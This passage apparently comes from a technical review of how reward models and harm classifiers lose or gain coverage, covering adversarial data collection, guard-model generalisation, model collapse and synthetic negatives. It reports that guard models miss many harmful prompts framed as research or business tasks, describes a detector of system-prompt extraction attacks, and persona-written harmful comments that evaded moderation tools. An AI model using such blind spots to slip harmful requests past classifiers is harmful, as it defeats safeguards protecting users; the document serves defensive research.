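| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

The middle column uses a random sample of the questions from workers trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. Adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and hurt on the other four. BERT itself scored significantly higher on nine of 12 outside tests when trained on standard questions than when trained on questions aimed at BERT, and the gap was more than ten points on six of them.

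Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT gave worse results than keeping a random sample of workers' attempts to fool it, possibly because the filter narrowed the range of questions. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts and 50 of the successful attempts. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them and the filter removed many of the date questions that remained. A developer who keeps only the negatives that a scorer gets wrong could lose whole subjects in the same way.

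Mixing in ordinary data recovered some of the lost performance. With 23,100 existing questions added, models trained on the attempts matched models trained on standard questions in more of the tests than before. RoBERTa models trained on the successes were still ten points behind on NewsQA.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more rounds would help. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. Other workers checked the labels, leaving about 7,000 statements per group. Experts wrote a separate test set about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

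Standard data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, training on the statements aimed at the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for standard data. Those statements were also more varied in their wording. The updated model gave significantly better data than the fixed one. This is direct evidence that negatives should keep adapting, at least when people write them. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect as a standard one.

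The gain did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside tests, training on any of the three kinds of data left the model's accuracy about where it started. Many rounds can therefore cover a familiar subject more thoroughly without preparing a model for new subjects.

### Recent tests of harm classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Newer results for harm classifiers mostly agree. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activations of language models to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. In the usual evaluation, training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also left out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out.

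With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual evaluation and 0.912 when datasets were left out. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Part of the reason is that prompts from the same dataset share recognisable features. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Standard remedies such as reweighting examples, balancing the classes and a form of adversarial training did not close the gap. Probes are much simpler than most guard models, so the gap may be a different size for guard models. But a generator's output can also have recognisable patterns, and a test set from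 the same generator would not reveal whether a classifier relies on them.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points. Most of the new prompts were harmful, whereas more than a third of the public ones were harmless. This difference explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because the model must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts to reach 91.0% overall, and it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Many of the new prompts presented requests as research or business tasks, so they may have been harder as well as unfamiliar.

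*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The developers left one of four attack families out of training at a time, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the missing family on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which probably helps a detector trained on three of them recognise the fourth. The result is good evidence of coverage across methods of one kind of attack. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the result doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar harmless prompts.

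### Training on a model's own output

Repeated self-training can also make a generator lose kinds of text it once produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this model collapse. When each model trains on its predecessor's output, rare kinds of text disappear first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range.

Rare categories can disappear from a generator's output even if each new generator exactly copies the proportions in a sample from the previous one. Suppose a category makes up 1% of the output and each sample has 100 texts. The first sample contains no example of the category with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If that happens, the category's share falls to zero and no later generation can bring it back. Otherwise, its share may rise or fall, and it can still disappear in a later round. Over many rounds, the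 probability that it has disappeared approaches 99%.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly trained new versions on the output of earlier ones. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, started at 34 on real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points when they discarded the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly.

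In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers usually add synthetic data to their existing data instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Loss on real stories rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output accumulated alongside the original stories. Replacing the data with an equally large, fully synthetic set still made the models worse, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

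They also analysed a linear model. If $E$ is the test error after the first round, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_n=nE\ \text{ with replacement},\qquad E_n\le E\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right)<1.65\,E\ \text{ with accumulation}$$

New data makes up a smaller share of the total in each round, so each round adds less error.

A generator can lose categories of output even when its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender, but later generators no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. If a generator supplies hard negatives, a detail it loses this way might be the error that the scorer needs in its training data.

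*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) proves that filtering synthetic examples by their similarity to an incomplete set of real ones can speed up model collapse. Such a filter keeps familiar examples and discards rare ones. A guard model that filters generated prompts could have the same effect if it rejects legitimate requests on subjects it seldom saw in training.

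Even if a category doesn't vanish, it can become too small to be useful. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore forecasts the probability that a generator's coverage of a rare category will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level.

### What carries over to reward models and classifiers

These results apply only indirectly to reward models and harm classifiers, because they don't generate their own training text. They can still lose coverage if the generator's output becomes less varied, and they can inherit mistakes if an earlier scorer supplies their labels.

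*GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that labels new pairs itself and then trains on them together with its earlier data. Its developers warn that wrong labels can spread over successive rounds, so they filter out unreliable ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines the related statistical question of whether labels from earlier models can cause a procedure to discard input variables that matter. The experiments on repeated training described earlier changed several things at once, so they don't isolate collapse. West-of-N's gains on human-labelled pairs shrank over the rounds. Ilin and colleagues' classifier got worse after the second round of reinforcement learning, but reversed labels could explain that decline.

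Keeping the original data in the training set protects performance on the cases it covers, but doesn't correct errors on cases it lacks. Suppose a reward model scores answers without punctuation too highly, and its labels on new pairs are used to train its successor. If the original human pairs contain no such answers, keeping them does nothing to correct the bias the successor learns from the new labels.

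A few corrections may not be enough either. Suppose people correctly label 10% of the pairs that compare punctuated and unpunctuated answers, and the old reward model mislabels the other 90%. If the new model can't tell which labels came from people, the loss is lowest at a score gap of

$$\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}=-2.2$$

The negative gap means the model still prefers the answer without punctuation. To reverse this preference, the developers would have to correct about 45% of the wrong labels, remove about 90% of them, or give the human labels more than nine times as much weight.

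### Ways to widen coverage

Developers can use several generators, as SingGuard-NSFA did with 74 models. The best evidence for mixing sources comes from Razin and colleagues, whose reward models became much worse at judging other models' answers when all the training pairs were on-policy. But many sources don't guarantee coverage. Fomin trained probes on many datasets, and they still did worse on unfamiliar ones. Generators that learned from similar data may also leave out the same errors.

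Replaying old negatives should prevent a scorer from forgetting how to catch them. APRM and DuoGuard both use replay, but neither study includes a test without it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results support keeping old data when training generators, which is only indirect evidence for scorers. Replay also can't supply examples of errors that no earlier round found.

Quotas work better for rare errors that developers can name, but they can't help with categories that aren't on the list. If an error occurs once in 100,000 ordinary responses, asking a language model to write 100 examples takes much less compute than sampling ten million responses. HaloGuard uses this approach with 2,940 subcategories. Sharma and colleagues' results also support covering several kinds of harmless content.

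GRAID, a method from Capital One, tries to place new examples by geometry. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, use it to train classifiers that sort harmful text into categories. It has two stages:

1. A fine-tuned language model receives a category and a vector representing an existing example. It writes a new text whose representation is close to that vector.
2. Another model rewrites the examples. An embedding model checks that each rewrite differs enough from its source, and a language model checks that it still belongs to the same category and follows the instructions. Rewrites that fail go back for another attempt.

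The training set starts with 600 examples per category. The geometric stage adds another 600, and the rewriting stage adds 1,200. To test whether the checks help, the researchers also trained classifiers on the same number of unchecked rewrites. The table gives average F1 across the categories.

| Test and classifier | Original data | With geometric examples | With checked rewrites too | With unchecked rewrites instead |
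|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checked rewrites gave better results than unchecked ones in all four cases, which is good evidence for checking synthetic examples. Unchecked rewrites improved on the geometric stage in only one case and made the classifier worse in another, even though they doubled the amount of data.

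The evidence for the geometric stage is weaker. This stage doubled the training data, and the main experiments include no comparison with 600 examples per category from a simpler method. On WildGuard, it lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75 for ModernBERT and from 0.78 to 0.77 for RoBERTa, although Rad and colleagues write that both stages improved every measure.

The geometric stage also starts from existing examples, so it mostly fills in the areas around them. It represents each text as the sum of its token vectors, which ignores their order, so "The guard threatened the prisoner" and "the prisoner threatened the guard" would have nearly the same representation. Spreading examples evenly in such a space doesn't ensure that they cover different meanings.

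### Harmful comments that existing detectors missed

Personas can also make a generator's output more varied. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, gave language models invented user profiles and had them write harmful comments in real Reddit threads. Each profile included a background, interests and typical comment length, and came with a randomly chosen strategy, such as provoking other users with a sensitive subject.

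Two versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API caught an average of 31.08% of the comments based on categories from CADD, an abusive language dataset, compared with 63.17% of CADD's own examples. The detectors caught 13.50% of the comments based on trolling strategies, compared with 24.24% and 28.69% on two existing trolling datasets.

Most of the comments seem to have been harmful. Two language model judges agreed with the intended label 96.8% of the time on average. In a test with 50 trolling comments and 50 harmless ones, the majority vote of five people was correct 96% of the time. But some detectors may not be meant to flag trolling, so a missed comment isn't necessarily an error by the detector's own rules.

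Personas made the comments more varied by most measures. With Llama-3.1, they increased the number of distinct words in the trolling experiment from 4,044 to 6,776. The main comparison of detectors has no version without personas, so it doesn't show that the added variety made the comments harder to detect. Many of the missed comments were close to detected ones on a map of their embeddings. Such maps distort distances, but this suggests that geometric methods could miss a blind spot within an area that already contains many examples.

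Lee and colleagues did not retrain the detectors on these comments. They note that their fixed list of strategies may miss new ones, and quotas have the same weakness.

### Testing for a blind spot

Developers can test for blind spots by keeping one generator out of training. They train the scorer on negatives from the other generators, then compare its accuracy on new examples from those generators with its accuracy on examples from the one they left out. Fomin's method leaves out a dataset instead of a generator. For a harm classifier, the harmless test prompts should also come from a new source, which was not the case in AdvGuard's evaluation. A good result applies only to the kinds of example in the test. Even if a scorer makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples of a category, its true error rate there could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

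Another test, reWordBench (Wu et al., 2025), changes the form of familiar examples by transforming a reward model's inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models lost much of their accuracy on the transformed inputs, and some fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other transformations. When used for alignment, it led to outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinary reward model.

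RM-Bench, from 2024, tests whether reward models detect small differences in content and ignore differences in style. When style favoured the wrong answer, even leading reward models averaged 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. RewardBench 2, from 2025, uses new prompts written by people and mostly tests whether a reward model can pick one good response out of four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

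Scores on both benchmarks reportedly correlate with performance in practice, though for RewardBench 2 the correlation is stronger for best-of-N sampling than for RLHF. A high-scoring reward model could still train a poor policy if the two had different base models. Other results also suggest that accuracy does not fully predict RLHF performance. Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy slowly, and Adv-RM made RLHF much more stable with hardly any change in the RewardBench score.

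Accuracy on a fixed test can't reliably predict how common a rare error will become after RLHF. If an error occurs in one response out of 100,000, a test with 2,000 responses has a 2% chance of including it, and best-of-64 sampling would encounter it on about 0.06% of prompts. Yet in the earlier example, the ideal RLHF policy makes the same error in 18% of its responses. A much stronger test is to train a policy and have people or an independent judge read its highest-scoring responses, but this costs more.
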